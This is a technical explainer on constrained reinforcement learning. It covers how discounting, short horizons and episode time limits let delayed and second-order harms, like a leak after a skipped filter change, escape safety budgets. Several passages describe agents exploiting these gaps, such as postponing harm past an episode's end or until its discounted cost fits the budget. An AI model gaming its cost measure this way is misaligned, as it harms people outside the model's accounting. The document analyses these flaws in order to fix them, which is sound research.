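# Delayed and Second-Order Costs of Harmful Actions in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

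## Rewards, costs and budgets in reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while limiting the harm it does. At every step, the designer supplies a reward for progress on the task and a cost for harm, and the program is trained to find behaviour that earns high reward while keeping total cost within a fixed limit. This is simplest when an action and its harm fall on the same step, as when a robot knocks over a vase. But much real harm comes later. A cost is delayed when, for example, a skipped repair leads to a leak months afterwards. It is second-order when an action does little damage itself but changes how people behave, and their behaviour does the damage. The usual ways of adding up cost count such harm at a fraction of its size or miss it entirely.

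### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a description of the new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy based on the rewards it receives.

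*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching on a low battery brings in more cans now but risks a loss soon after, and an agent that considered only the next reward could misjudge this tradeoff.

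The can problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter treats this as a requirement on how the designer describes the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement is easy to violate. For example, if a machine's filter clogs over several months and the state description leaves out the filter's age, two situations can look identical to the agent but have different futures.

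What the agent maximises is the expected return, a sum of future rewards. For tasks that end, such as a game, a plain sum will do. For tasks that go on indefinitely a plain sum can be infinite, so the standard definition multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, it gives more weight to distant rewards. The textbook chapter introduces discounting to keep an endless sum finite. Discounting gives later events less weight even if nobody has decided that they matter less.

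### Costs and budgets

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second number at every step, the cost c, and a budget d. The problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ γ_rᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and Σ is the sum over steps t. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the theory for a single controller that has several aims and minimises one cost while holding others under fixed limits. In machine learning, the usual problem is to maximise a reward while limiting one or more costs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give reward and cost separate discount factors, γ_r and γ_c, as above. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use a single γ for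 both.

The budget limits the average cost. If an accident has a cost of 20 and happens in one run out of twenty, the average cost is 1, so the policy exactly meets a budget of 1. Some of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare are stricter and require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1. This condition suits a quantity such as the pressure in a tank, but an agent that skips a repair still satisfies it at that step, because the cost at that step is zero.

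Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to keep cost separate from reward instead of subtracting a penalty for each accident. First, the designer knows what level of safety is wanted but has no formula for converting it into the right penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not ensure safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the first difficulty with a reward signal that has to weigh a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency.

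A budget lets the designer specify the outcome and leaves the size of the penalty to the training procedure. It also suits most safety requirements, which Ray and colleagues describe as having a saturation point, where the requirement is met and lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. They also conjecture that cost functions are easier to reuse across tasks than reward functions. A cost function for striking a human applies whatever the agent is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product provides little information about how to assemble another.

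Ray and colleagues address a long-standing criticism of constrained reinforcement learning. Someone still has to write the cost function, and an error in it produces an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward does, so constraints may only move the problem. They reply that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. That seems right, but people who judge behaviour on the day it happens will mark down only the harm they can see that day, so most of the criticism still applies to harm that comes later.

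### The Lagrangian method

Most of the practical methods that follow build on one idea from constrained optimisation. The algorithm attaches a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of cost, and repeats three steps:

1. Form a penalised reward, r − λc.
2. Improve the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the penalised reward in place of the reward.
3. Measure the policy's expected cost J_c. Raise λ if J_c is above d, and lower it (never below zero) if J_c is below d.

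The usual rule for the third step adds α(J_c − d) to λ, where α is a small step size. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper by Ray and colleagues, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. Constrained reinforcement learning instead has the designer set an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

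In an invented example, a careful trip earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.01 collisions on average, while a reckless trip earns 12 and causes 0.2. The budget is 0.05 collisions per trip.

| Fine λ | Careful trip, net | Reckless trip, net | Policy chosen | Change in λ (α = 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.95 | 11.00 | reckless | +3.0 |
| 8 | 9.92 | 10.40 | reckless | +3.0 |
| 11 | 9.89 | 9.80 | careful | −0.8 |
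| 10.2 | 9.90 | 9.96 | reckless | +3.0 |

The fine never settles, but keeps moving above and below about 10.5, the value at which the two kinds of trip are equally good. Over a long run, the car drives recklessly on about 21% of trips. That share uses up the budget (0.21 × 0.2 + 0.79 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05) and is the best the car can do under the constraint as written. The constraint limits only the average, so it allows reckless driving on a fifth of trips whether or not anyone wants that.

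The best policy here is a mixture because of the budget, not because of the particular figures. In an MDP without constraints, there is always a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that, if any policy meets M constraints, there is an optimal randomised policy that needs at most M more actions than a policy that does not randomise. With one budget, that allows one extra action, which here is the reckless trip alongside the careful one. The mixture gives another reason to keep cost out of the reward. The car should always be reckless if the fine is below 10.5 and always careful if it is above, so no fixed fine makes the mixture the only best policy.

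Folding cost into reward, the first step of the method, assumes that both have the same discount factor. Wachi and colleagues state the identity behind this step for the case γ_r = γ_c, where the discounted sum of r − λc equals the discounted sum of r minus λ times the discounted sum of c. If the discount factors differ, the algorithm has to estimate the two sums separately. It is therefore convenient to give harm whatever discount factor suited the reward, whether or not anyone considered how far ahead the harm might lie.

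Ray and colleagues tested the method on 18 simulated tasks in which a robot moves through clutter towards a goal. They scaled the results so that PPO, a common training algorithm with no constraint, scored 1 on reward and 1 on cost in excess of the budget. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier nearly met the budget, with an excess of 0.026, but its reward fell to 0.24. A rival method, Constrained Policy Optimization, kept a reward of 0.784 but left an excess of 0.593. By default, these environments charge a cost of 1 on the same step that the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object or entering a hazardous area. The experiments are therefore good evidence about immediate costs but very little evidence about delayed ones, for which the slow adjustment of λ becomes a problem in itself.

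### Delayed, late-observed and second-order costs

"The cost came late" can describe several different situations. Suppose an agent controls a chemical plant and skips a filter change at step 0.

A delayed cost is harm that occurs many steps after the action that caused it. For example, an agent might skip a filter change, and the worn filter might hold until step 300, then fail and leak fluid. Before step 300 there is no leak to detect, so the cost signal is correctly zero and a better sensor would not change that. Only a prediction could connect the skipped change with the leak in advance.

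A late-observed cost is recorded some time after the harm occurs. For example, a filter fails at step 5, fluid seeps into the ground from then on, and a groundwater test reveals it at step 300. The cost log shows zeros until a large number at step 300, just as it would for a delayed cost, where the harm itself occurs at step 300. Engineers can shorten the lag in observation by testing more often, and once they know when the seepage began, they can correct the date of the cost in the log. To assign a delayed cost to a decision at step 0, however, someone has to work out which of 300 steps of decisions was responsible.

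A second-order cost arises when people or other agents respond to an action's first effect, or when that effect changes later data. Suppose the agent skips a filter change and the filter lasts anyway. The plant's operators notice that the agent skips changes without trouble and begin to skip their own inspections, and later a pump fails because of a fault that an inspector would have caught. The harm can also come through the plant's logs, which now contain many skipped changes followed by nothing bad, if an engineer trains the next controller on them. The main problem here is modelling these responses and changes in the data, rather than the length of the horizon. If the operators in the agent's training simulator always do their inspections, the pump never fails there, and the expected cost is zero however long the horizon or light the discounting.

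The categories overlap in practice. The pump failure is both second-order and delayed, and if nobody checks the pump for a month, it is also late-observed. It still helps to ask when each harm happened, when someone recorded it, and whether it depended on anybody's reaction, because a remedy for one problem can leave the others unsolved.

Delayed costs are different from latency, the lag in sensors, actuators and networks that control engineers have studied for decades. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys reinforcement learning methods for handling latency. With an observation delay of τ steps, the agent at time t sees the state from time t − τ. With an action delay of τ steps, the command that takes effect at time t is the one the agent issued at time t − τ. Either delay breaks the Markov property, because what happens next depends on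 a state the agent has not yet seen or on commands that have not yet taken effect. Even a small delay can make a stable system unstable. One common fix is to add recent observations and actions to the state.

Delayed costs can occur without any sensor or actuator latency. A plant with perfect instruments and instant valves can still spring a leak 300 steps after a skipped filter change. If the state includes the filter's condition, the leak doesn't break the Markov property and the decision problem is standard, but the algorithm may still undercount the harm because of how it adds up costs. Latency can make a late-observed cost worse if the lagging sensor is the one that detects harm, but these lags usually last a few control steps and distort the agent's estimate of the current state. Delayed and second-order costs are difficult because the agent has to predict the later consequences of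 its actions.

### The filter example

The running example is a simplified version of the plant. At a maintenance step, the agent either changes a filter or skips the change.

- Skipping saves 1 unit of reward, at once.
- Skipping also causes a leak with a cost of 20, exactly k steps later. Every other step has a cost of zero.
- The budget is d = 1.

In this basic version, the leak is certain, the cost signal registers it on the step when it happens, and nobody changes their behaviour because of it, so it is only a delayed cost. The number k can be 10 or several hundred.

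Without discounting, one skipped change incurs a cost of twenty times the budget d, so a policy can stay within d only if it skips the change in at most one run out of twenty. A sensible plant manager would judge the skip much the same whether the leak came next week or next year. However, the constraint compares d with a discounted sum, in which the leak counts as 20γ_c^k.

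## How discounting and short horizons shrink a delayed cost

A discount factor of 0.99 reduces a cost's weight by 1% for each step of delay, and the reductions compound, so the weight halves every 69 steps. The table shows the effect on the leak's cost in the filter example, and the share of runs in which a policy can skip the filter change and still keep its average cost within the budget.

| Delay k (steps) | Leak counts as (γ_c = 0.99) | Runs in which the agent can skip | Leak counts as (γ_c = 0.999) | Runs in which the agent can skip |
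| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 7.32 | 14% | 18.1 | 6% |
| 300 | 0.98 | 100% | 14.8 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.13 | 100% | 12.1 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 100% | 7.35 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

With γ_c = 0.99, a leak 298 steps away has a discounted cost slightly above 1, which puts a policy that always skips just over the budget. At 299 steps the discounted cost is 0.99, so the agent can skip every time and stay within the budget. Under the Lagrangian method, λ then falls to zero, and the agent trains as though leaks had no cost.

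In general, a harm of size C fits a budget d once its delay reaches

k = ln(C/d) / (−ln γ_c) ≈ ln(C/d) × 1/(1−γ_c)

The factor 1/(1−γ_c) is the effective horizon, about 100 steps when γ_c is 0.99. The cutoff is gradual, with the first 100 steps holding 63% of the weight in an infinite discounted sum and the first 300 holding 95%. Because C/d is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3, the leak's discounted cost fits the budget if it arrives after about three effective horizons. Raising γ_c to 0.999 increases the required delay from 299 steps to 2,995, but every discount factor below 1 has such a delay. The severity of the harm has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. With γ_c at 0.99, a leak a hundred times as bad, with a cost of 2,000, still fits the budget after 757 steps.

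A budget of zero would rule out the skip at any delay if the cost were computed exactly, since even 0.0009 is more than zero. In practice, the algorithm estimates the cost from samples or with a neural network, and an error of 0.001 is enough to hide a cost that small.

The discount factor γ_c applies per step, so its effect on a delayed cost also depends on how long a step lasts. With γ_c = 0.99, a harm one week away keeps 18% of its weight if a step is an hour, but a harm only ten minutes away keeps 0.2% if a step is a second. Halving the control interval without changing γ_c therefore halves the effective horizon in real time.

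The agent can even stay within the budget while causing harm that never stops. Suppose a maintenance step is due every 100 steps, the agent always skips it, and each skip leads to a leak 344 steps later. From step 344 onwards, the plant leaks every 100 steps. The total cost is infinite, but the discounted cost is 0.99.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for problems without a budget. If a robot can reach its goal but can also move in a cycle, then for some choice of costs and discount factor, the best discounted policy has infinite total cost. In the paper's example, a robot starts at square 0 of a row and has to reach square 5. A step taken from square x costs x + 1, so the walk to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the costs stop. The robot can instead stay at square 0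 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and 11.43 for walking, so the best discounted policy is to stay at square 0 and never reach the goal.

In this example, any discount factor above about 0.916 gets the robot to its goal. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) cites a theorem that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold, above which the optimal policy no longer changes as the discount factor rises. But to compute this threshold, a designer would first need an accurate model of the late costs. Georgiev and colleagues accept that a carefully chosen discount factor could avoid the trap, though they still regard discounting as an unreliable heuristic.

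### Turning a limit per episode into a discounted budget

People usually state a safety limit without discounting, such as at most 100 dangerous actions in a 1,000-step episode. An algorithm that uses discounted sums needs the same limit in discounted form, and the conversion is a second source of error.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give a typical conversion. Their method aims to keep the expected cost within the budget from every starting state where that is possible, instead of only on average. In two of their robot tasks, a dangerous action costs 1 and the limit is a rate of 10%. For an episode of N steps they set

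d = 0.1 × (1 − γ_c^N)/(1 − γ_c) ≈ 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10

The formula assumes, as they state, that the costs occur uniformly over the episode. If they do not, the same number of dangerous actions can give very different totals:

| When the 100 dangerous actions occur (episode of 1,000 steps) | Discounted cost |
| --- | --- |
| In the first 100 steps | 63.4 |
| Evenly through the episode | 10 |
| In the last 100 steps | 0.007 |

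The error can go in either direction. A robot that acts dangerously for its first 11 steps and then stops has a discounted cost of 10.5 and exceeds the budget, although only 1.1% of its steps are dangerous. A robot that acts safely for 230 steps and dangerously for the remaining 770 has a discounted cost of 9.9 and meets the budget, although 77% of its steps are dangerous. Training can therefore satisfy the budget by postponing harm instead of avoiding it, and may do so if postponing it is easier.

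Ma and colleagues checked their trained policies against the undiscounted rate, which would have revealed a serious failure of the conversion. The rate averaged 6.4% on one task, where 3 of 100 test episodes exceeded the limit, and 6.1% on the other, where 8 of 100 did. The assumption caused little error on these tasks, probably because the robot moves among scattered obstacles and can hit one at any time. A task in which most of the costs arrive late would be a much harder test.

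When every episode is finite, a designer can avoid the conversion by not discounting the cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026) do this in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, where they define a separate cost discount factor and set it to 1 in their experiments.

However, papers often use the same discount factor for both sums because it is more convenient. In *FISAR*, a method for steadily reducing constraint violations during training, Sun, Kim and How (2020) acknowledge that the two factors can differ but use the same one "for notational simplicity". Ma and colleagues also list 0.99 for both. Even the reward's discount factor may owe more to habit than to the task, since Lefebvre and Durand observe that practitioners tend to adopt the large values common in research on Atari games. When the cost shares that factor, a value carried over from Atari research can also determine how much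 a harm such as a chemical leak counts.

### Episodes that end before the harm

A hard cut-off removes a late cost completely, while discounting only shrinks it. If training episodes last H steps and the leak happens after step H, it never appears in the data, so it contributes nothing to the total cost however large it is, even with γ_c set to 1. The same applies to a planner that simulates H steps ahead and ignores everything after that.

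*Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how design choices affect simulated walking robots, gives 1,000 steps as the default episode limit in two widely used families of tasks. It lists the handling of this limit among the factors that affect the learned policy, and says researchers often overlook it or leave it undocumented. With a cost discount factor γ_c of 0.99, the limit hardly matters for a steady stream of costs, because only 0.004% of their total weight lies beyond step 1,000, but with a factor of 0.999, 37% does. A designer who raises γ_c to give delayed harm more weight therefore also has to lengthen the episodes or account for later costs in some other way.

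*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. In some tasks, such as a race, the limit is part of the task, and nothing after it matters. In others, the task has no natural end, and the designer restarts the simulation periodically only to give the agent more varied experience. An algorithm that treats the second kind of limit like the first will ignore everything that would have happened if the task had continued.

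One of their examples shows how this encourages harm. An agent starts in state A, where it can wait, which earns nothing, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and it receives a penalty of 1 at every step there. If the episode ends after T steps and the agent knows how much time remains, the best policy is to wait T − 1 steps and then jump, collecting the reward before any penalty. They saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot with a limit of 300 steps. When they gave it the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

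The filter example has the same structure. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the algorithm does not discount, and a leak follows 300 steps after a skip. A skip at step 700 or later adds no cost, because the leak would happen after the episode ends. An agent that knows the time can learn to maintain the filter until step 700 and skip every change after that. If the agent does not know the time and the maintenance steps are evenly spaced, it sees a leak after about 70% of skips and learns an average cost of 14 instead of 20. Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent the remaining time when the task really ends at the time limit. If the plant keeps running after the episode ends, this information would only help the agent exploit the cut-off.

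For tasks that continue, they recommend bootstrapping, in which the algorithm uses its own estimate of the future in place of the part it has not observed. For costs, this requires a cost critic, a learned estimate V_c of the future cost from each state. (A critic can also estimate the cost of each action in a state.) After a step with cost c that leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards

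- c, if the process has really ended, or
- c + γ_c V_c(s′) otherwise, including when the episode has merely run out of time.

With the reward version of this rule, short training episodes do not always lead to short-sighted policies. The one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, where a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets, the agent trained on episodes of 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, it far outperformed the same algorithm without bootstrapping. *Learning to Locomote* also reports large gains from bootstrapping at the time limit, particularly for two simulated robots that reach the limit often.

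These tasks suit the method, though, because later steps resemble earlier ones. The thousandth hop is much like the tenth, so an estimate learned within 200 steps remains accurate afterwards. But if a leak takes 300 steps to develop, and every episode starts with a new filter and lasts 200 steps, no episode ever contains a leak. The critic is trained only on zero costs, so it predicts zero at the end of the episode, and bootstrapping adds nothing. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions, and that an agent that always starts from the same place may be unable to explore enough to make them. They suggest randomising the starting states.

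For the filter, that would mean starting some episodes with a change already overdue. Suppose one episode begins 150 steps after a skip and runs until the leak at step 300. With γ_c = 0.99, the critic can learn from it that a state 200 steps after a skip has a future cost of 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 7.32. If another episode begins at the skip and stops in that state 200 steps later, bootstrapping gives the skip a cost of 7.32 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.98. The critic can therefore account for the leak using two short episodes, provided that the state includes the time since the skip. But the leak's discounted cost still fits the budget, so a designer has to fix the discounting as well as the cut-off.

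### Do the reasons for discounting apply to harm?

Discounting is standard for good reasons, but most of them are computational or statistical and may not justify giving less weight to harm to other people.

A single leak has a finite cost, so the textbook reason for discounting, keeping an endless sum finite, does not apply to it. The undiscounted sum grows without limit only if the harm recurs forever, as in the plant that leaks every 100 steps, and a designer would presumably want to know about that. Georgiev and colleagues mention two ways to get a finite number without discounting the costs, by stopping the count when the task ends or by using the average cost per step.

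Discounting also makes theoretical guarantees possible. Tangri and Calliess bound how far one policy update can overshoot the cost limit, and their bound is proportional to √δ/(1−γ_c)² when γ_c is close to 1, where δ limits how much the policy can change in one update. Moving γ_c from 0.99 to 0.999 loosens this bound about a hundredfold, unless δ shrinks by a factor of about 10,000, which would make learning extremely slow. At γ_c = 1, the setting of their own experiments, the bound is infinite, so there is no guarantee. Their method was still reasonably safe with undiscounted costs. They aimed to keep the probability of exceeding the cost limit to 2% or less, and the method achieved this in all 30 training runs on one task and in 87% of runs on each of the other two.

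It is more persuasive to read γ as a survival probability. If the process ends at each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does, then a cost at step t occurs with probability γᵗ. The discounted sum then equals the expected undiscounted harm, without treating later harm as less important. However, the probability must be that the harm is still possible, which is often quite different from the probability that the agent is still in use. If the operators replace the agent at step 150, the worn filter still leaks at step 300. If only closing the plant could prevent the leak, and the chance of closure is 1 in 10,000 at each step, the right discount factor is 0.9999 and the leak counts as 19.4.

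Someone might also notice the worn filter and change it. If the chance of this were 1% at each step, the leak at step 300 really would have an expected cost of 0.98. But that chance belongs in the model of the plant, because it depends on the filter and the inspections. If it were built into the discount factor, it would apply to every kind of harm, including those that no inspector could find.

Noise is another reason to discount future costs, because an algorithm collects more random variation the further ahead it adds them up. However, noise does not justify a horizon much shorter than the delay of the harm. Suppose the cost reading at each step carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in the discounted sum then has standard deviation σ/√(1−γ_c²), which is about 7σ for a discount factor γ_c of 0.99 and 22σ for 0.999. For a leak 300 steps away, raising γ_c from 0.99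 to 0.999 triples the noise but multiplies the leak's contribution by 15, from 0.98 to 14.8. The leak's contribution is largest relative to the noise when γ_c² = k/(k+1), where k is the delay in steps. This gives an effective horizon of about twice the delay, or 600 steps here.

Some of the instability at high discount factors also seems to come from mishandled time limits. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO, a common training algorithm, often diverged with a discount factor of 1 when the agent did not know how much time remained. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input helped most at this discount factor, which suggests that the mishandled time limit caused much of the instability.

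The best technical argument for a short horizon is that the agent's model of the world may be wrong. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study an agent that estimates a model from data and then plans with it. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the problem and defines how good a policy is, from the planning discount factor, which is a setting of the algorithm that the designer can change.

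"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" proves that, for given rewards, the number of policies that could be optimal grows with the discount factor used for planning. With 10 states and 2 actions, it rises from 1 when the factor is 0 (if no rewards tie) to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as the factor approaches 1. More candidates raise the risk of choosing one that merely fits the errors in the model, just as a curve with too many parameters fits the noise in its data. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with between 5 and 50 short records of experience and policies evaluated at a discount factor of 0.99, planning with a lower factor could give better policies. The best planning factor tended to rise as the data increased.

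This result is about how to find a good policy. Jiang and colleagues evaluate every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, whatever factor the planner used, and do not suggest that later rewards matter less. The result therefore does not justify checking a safety budget with the shorter horizon. Their guarantee is also weak when the gap between the two factors is large. If the planner uses 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 90 times the largest single-step reward from the shorter horizon alone, when the most any policy can earn is 100 times that reward.

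The random problems also differ from the filter example because each action leads at random to one of five of the ten states, so the effect of any one choice probably fades within a few steps. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. One such feature is how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, a measure that Lefebvre and Durand build on. If the choice changes them very little, planning ahead helps little. In the filter example, skipping and changing lead with certainty to different states, so this measure takes its maximum value and the theory does not guarantee that a short horizon is safe.

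Lefebvre and Durand extend the argument to agents that cannot observe the full state, and conclude that short horizons may be especially useful for them. But their theorem assumes that the agent's summary of its past keeps everything relevant to the current state. An agent that does not track its filter's age fails this condition. Skipping a filter change appears to that agent to have no effect on what happens next, so a short horizon looks harmless.

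Shortening the horizon replaces an unreliable prediction with zero. This is cautious for a distant reward, because the agent does not count on a gain that may never come, but for a distant cost zero is the most optimistic value possible. The planner in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chooses a horizon for each state and looks less far ahead where its model's errors accumulate faster. This made learning more efficient and seems sensible for rewards. If the planner treated costs the same way, it would miss delayed costs in the states where its model is least accurate, which are likely to include rare failures.

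Impatience is a poor reason to discount harm to others. The owner of the plant may prefer profit now to the same profit next year, and a discounted reward can represent that preference. But the people who live near the leak do not share in the saving, and the owner's preference does not reduce their injury.

Investment offers a somewhat better argument for discounting, and it may be why Georgiev and colleagues, who consider discounting dangerous in robotics, allow that it might suit financial markets. If the owner skips the filter change and invests the unit saved at about 1% per step, it grows to 20.4 by step 300, enough to pay for a leak that costs 20. This would justify a discount factor of 0.99 if the investment earned that much and the money went to the people harmed. If each step is an hour, the investment would have to return about 1% an hour. If the leak kills someone, no return would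 justify the discount, because money cannot undo the harm.

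## Total, average and separately discounted costs

A designer who wants late harm to count can change how the constraint measures cost. It can add up costs without discounting them, limit the long-run average cost per step, or keep discounting but give cost a factor γ_c closer to 1 than the reward's γ_r. All three count late harm that a shared discount factor would make negligible, but each has its own limitation.

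### Total cost

The simplest change is to set γ_c to 1:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

In the filter example, the leak then counts as 20 however late it happens, so the agent can skip the filter change in at most 5% of runs.

Adding up costs without discounting works if the sum is finite. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2017) studies transient problems. In the simplest version, the process ends after at most K steps on average under every stationary policy, meaning a policy that depends on the state but not on the time. If no step costs more than some maximum, the expected total is at most K times that maximum.

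The bound has to hold for bad policies as well as good ones. A plant satisfies it if, at every step, there is some chance of closure that the agent cannot influence. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the plant's expected lifetime is 10,000 steps. If a filter change is due every 100 steps, and the agent always skips it and causes a leak 300 steps later, the expected total cost is about 1,950. The bound fails for the robot in the example from Georgiev and colleagues, because the robot could stay on its starting square forever and incur infinite total cost.

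Undiscounted costs need not make planning harder. Feinberg and Huang convert a transient problem into a discounted one with the same optimal actions by rescaling the cost in each state according to how much longer the process can be expected to run. Under their conditions, the new problem has a discount factor of 1 − 1/K. For the plant, this is 0.9999, which equals its chance of surviving each step.

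A budget on total cost only makes sense for a particular length of operation. If even a well-run plant has an unavoidable cost of 0.001 per step, it uses up a budget of 1 after 1,000 steps, and no policy can comply beyond that point. A plant that runs ten times as long needs ten times the budget, and for a plant with no planned end date, no finite budget is enough.

### Long-run average cost

For tasks that go on indefinitely, the designer can limit a rate instead:

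lim (1/N) E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(N−1)] ≤ l, as N grows without limit

Here l is the largest acceptable cost per step. If a filter change is due every 100 steps, an agent that always skips it causes an average cost of 20/100 = 0.2 per step, however long each leak takes to develop. A limit of 0.01 would allow it to skip 5% of changes. The plant whose endless leaks had a discounted cost of 0.99 also has an average cost of 0.2, twenty times this limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) states the general point that a bound on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the corresponding bound on the long-run average.

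In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) make the stronger claim that training with discounted cost constraints pushes algorithms towards policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term". This follows from how discounting works, and they do not test it separately. They instead propose Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO), a deep-learning algorithm that limits average cost directly.

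An alternative is to raise the discount factor of an existing algorithm. In theory, if the factor is close enough to 1, a policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also optimal for the average. However, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) notes that deep-learning algorithms typically fail when the factor is too close to 1, and proves that the usual guarantees for each update become meaningless as it approaches 1.

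ACPO replaces discounted future cost with a quantity called the bias. The bias of a state is the total amount by which future costs exceed the policy's average J_c:

bias(s) = E[(c₀ − J_c) + (c₁ − J_c) + …], starting from state s

The advantage of an action is how much it raises this sum compared with what the policy normally does. Suppose the current policy always changes the filter, so its average cost is zero. A single skip then has a cost advantage of 20, however long the cost is delayed. A new policy that always skips does so once every 100 steps, which raises the average cost by 20/100 = 0.2. This calculation averages the old policy's advantages over the states and actions of the new one. By an identity that both papers use, it always gives the exact change in average cost.

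The algorithm does not know which states a new policy will visit, so it uses those of the old policy and keeps each change small. An update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, and estimate its average cost and the reward and cost advantages of its actions.
2. Among policies very close to the current one, find the one with the highest expected reward advantage whose predicted average cost is within l.
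3. If no such policy exists, take a recovery step that mainly reduces cost and, with a smaller weight, reduces reward, since in these tasks earning less reward also tends to mean less cost.
4. Shrink the step until the constraint approximately holds. If ten attempts fail, keep the old policy.

Agnihotri and colleagues bound how far the cost can exceed its limit after an update. The bound is looser when the process takes longer to settle into its long-run pattern. Leaks that take 300 steps to develop slow that settling, so the guarantee is likely to be weak for the harms where it matters most. The advantage estimate used in practice also handles long delays poorly. It combines prediction errors from later steps, but multiplies their weight by 0.95 for each step of delay, which leaves about 2 × 10⁻⁷ after 300 steps. The leak can therefore affect the estimated cost of the skip only if the cost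 critic has already learned to predict the leak.

They tested ACPO on four kinds of simulated task:

- In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving in a circle but incurs a cost if the circle is too large.
- In Gather, it collects green balls and has to avoid red ones.
- In Grid, it controls traffic lights in a three-by-three road network, and no light may stay red for more than 5 seconds.
- In Bottleneck, it controls some of the vehicles where traffic merges, and must not keep the others at low speed for more than 10 seconds.

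The main baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a close variant, PCPO, both with a discount factor of 0.999. On Gather with a point-like robot, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than PCPO's, with no more constraint violations. With a four-legged robot, ACPO gained 41.1% over CPO and 61.5% over PCPO and met the constraint. On Grid and Bottleneck, it exceeded the limit more often but still outperformed the other methods. Agnihotri and colleagues also tried PPO and Zhang and Ross's average-reward algorithm with a fixed penalty for cost. In three of the environments, no penalty, large or small, satisfied the constraint.

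These results are good evidence that ACPO trains well, but they do little to show that it prevents delayed harm. In all four tasks, the costs come within seconds of the actions that cause them. The evaluation runs lasted 1,000 steps, which is also the effective horizon of the discounted baselines, so discounting could not have removed much of the cost from CPO's estimates. Better advantage estimates and the recovery step probably explain more of the gain than the change of criterion does. A fairer test of whether ACPO prevents delayed harm would use a task in which the cost arrives after several effective horizons.

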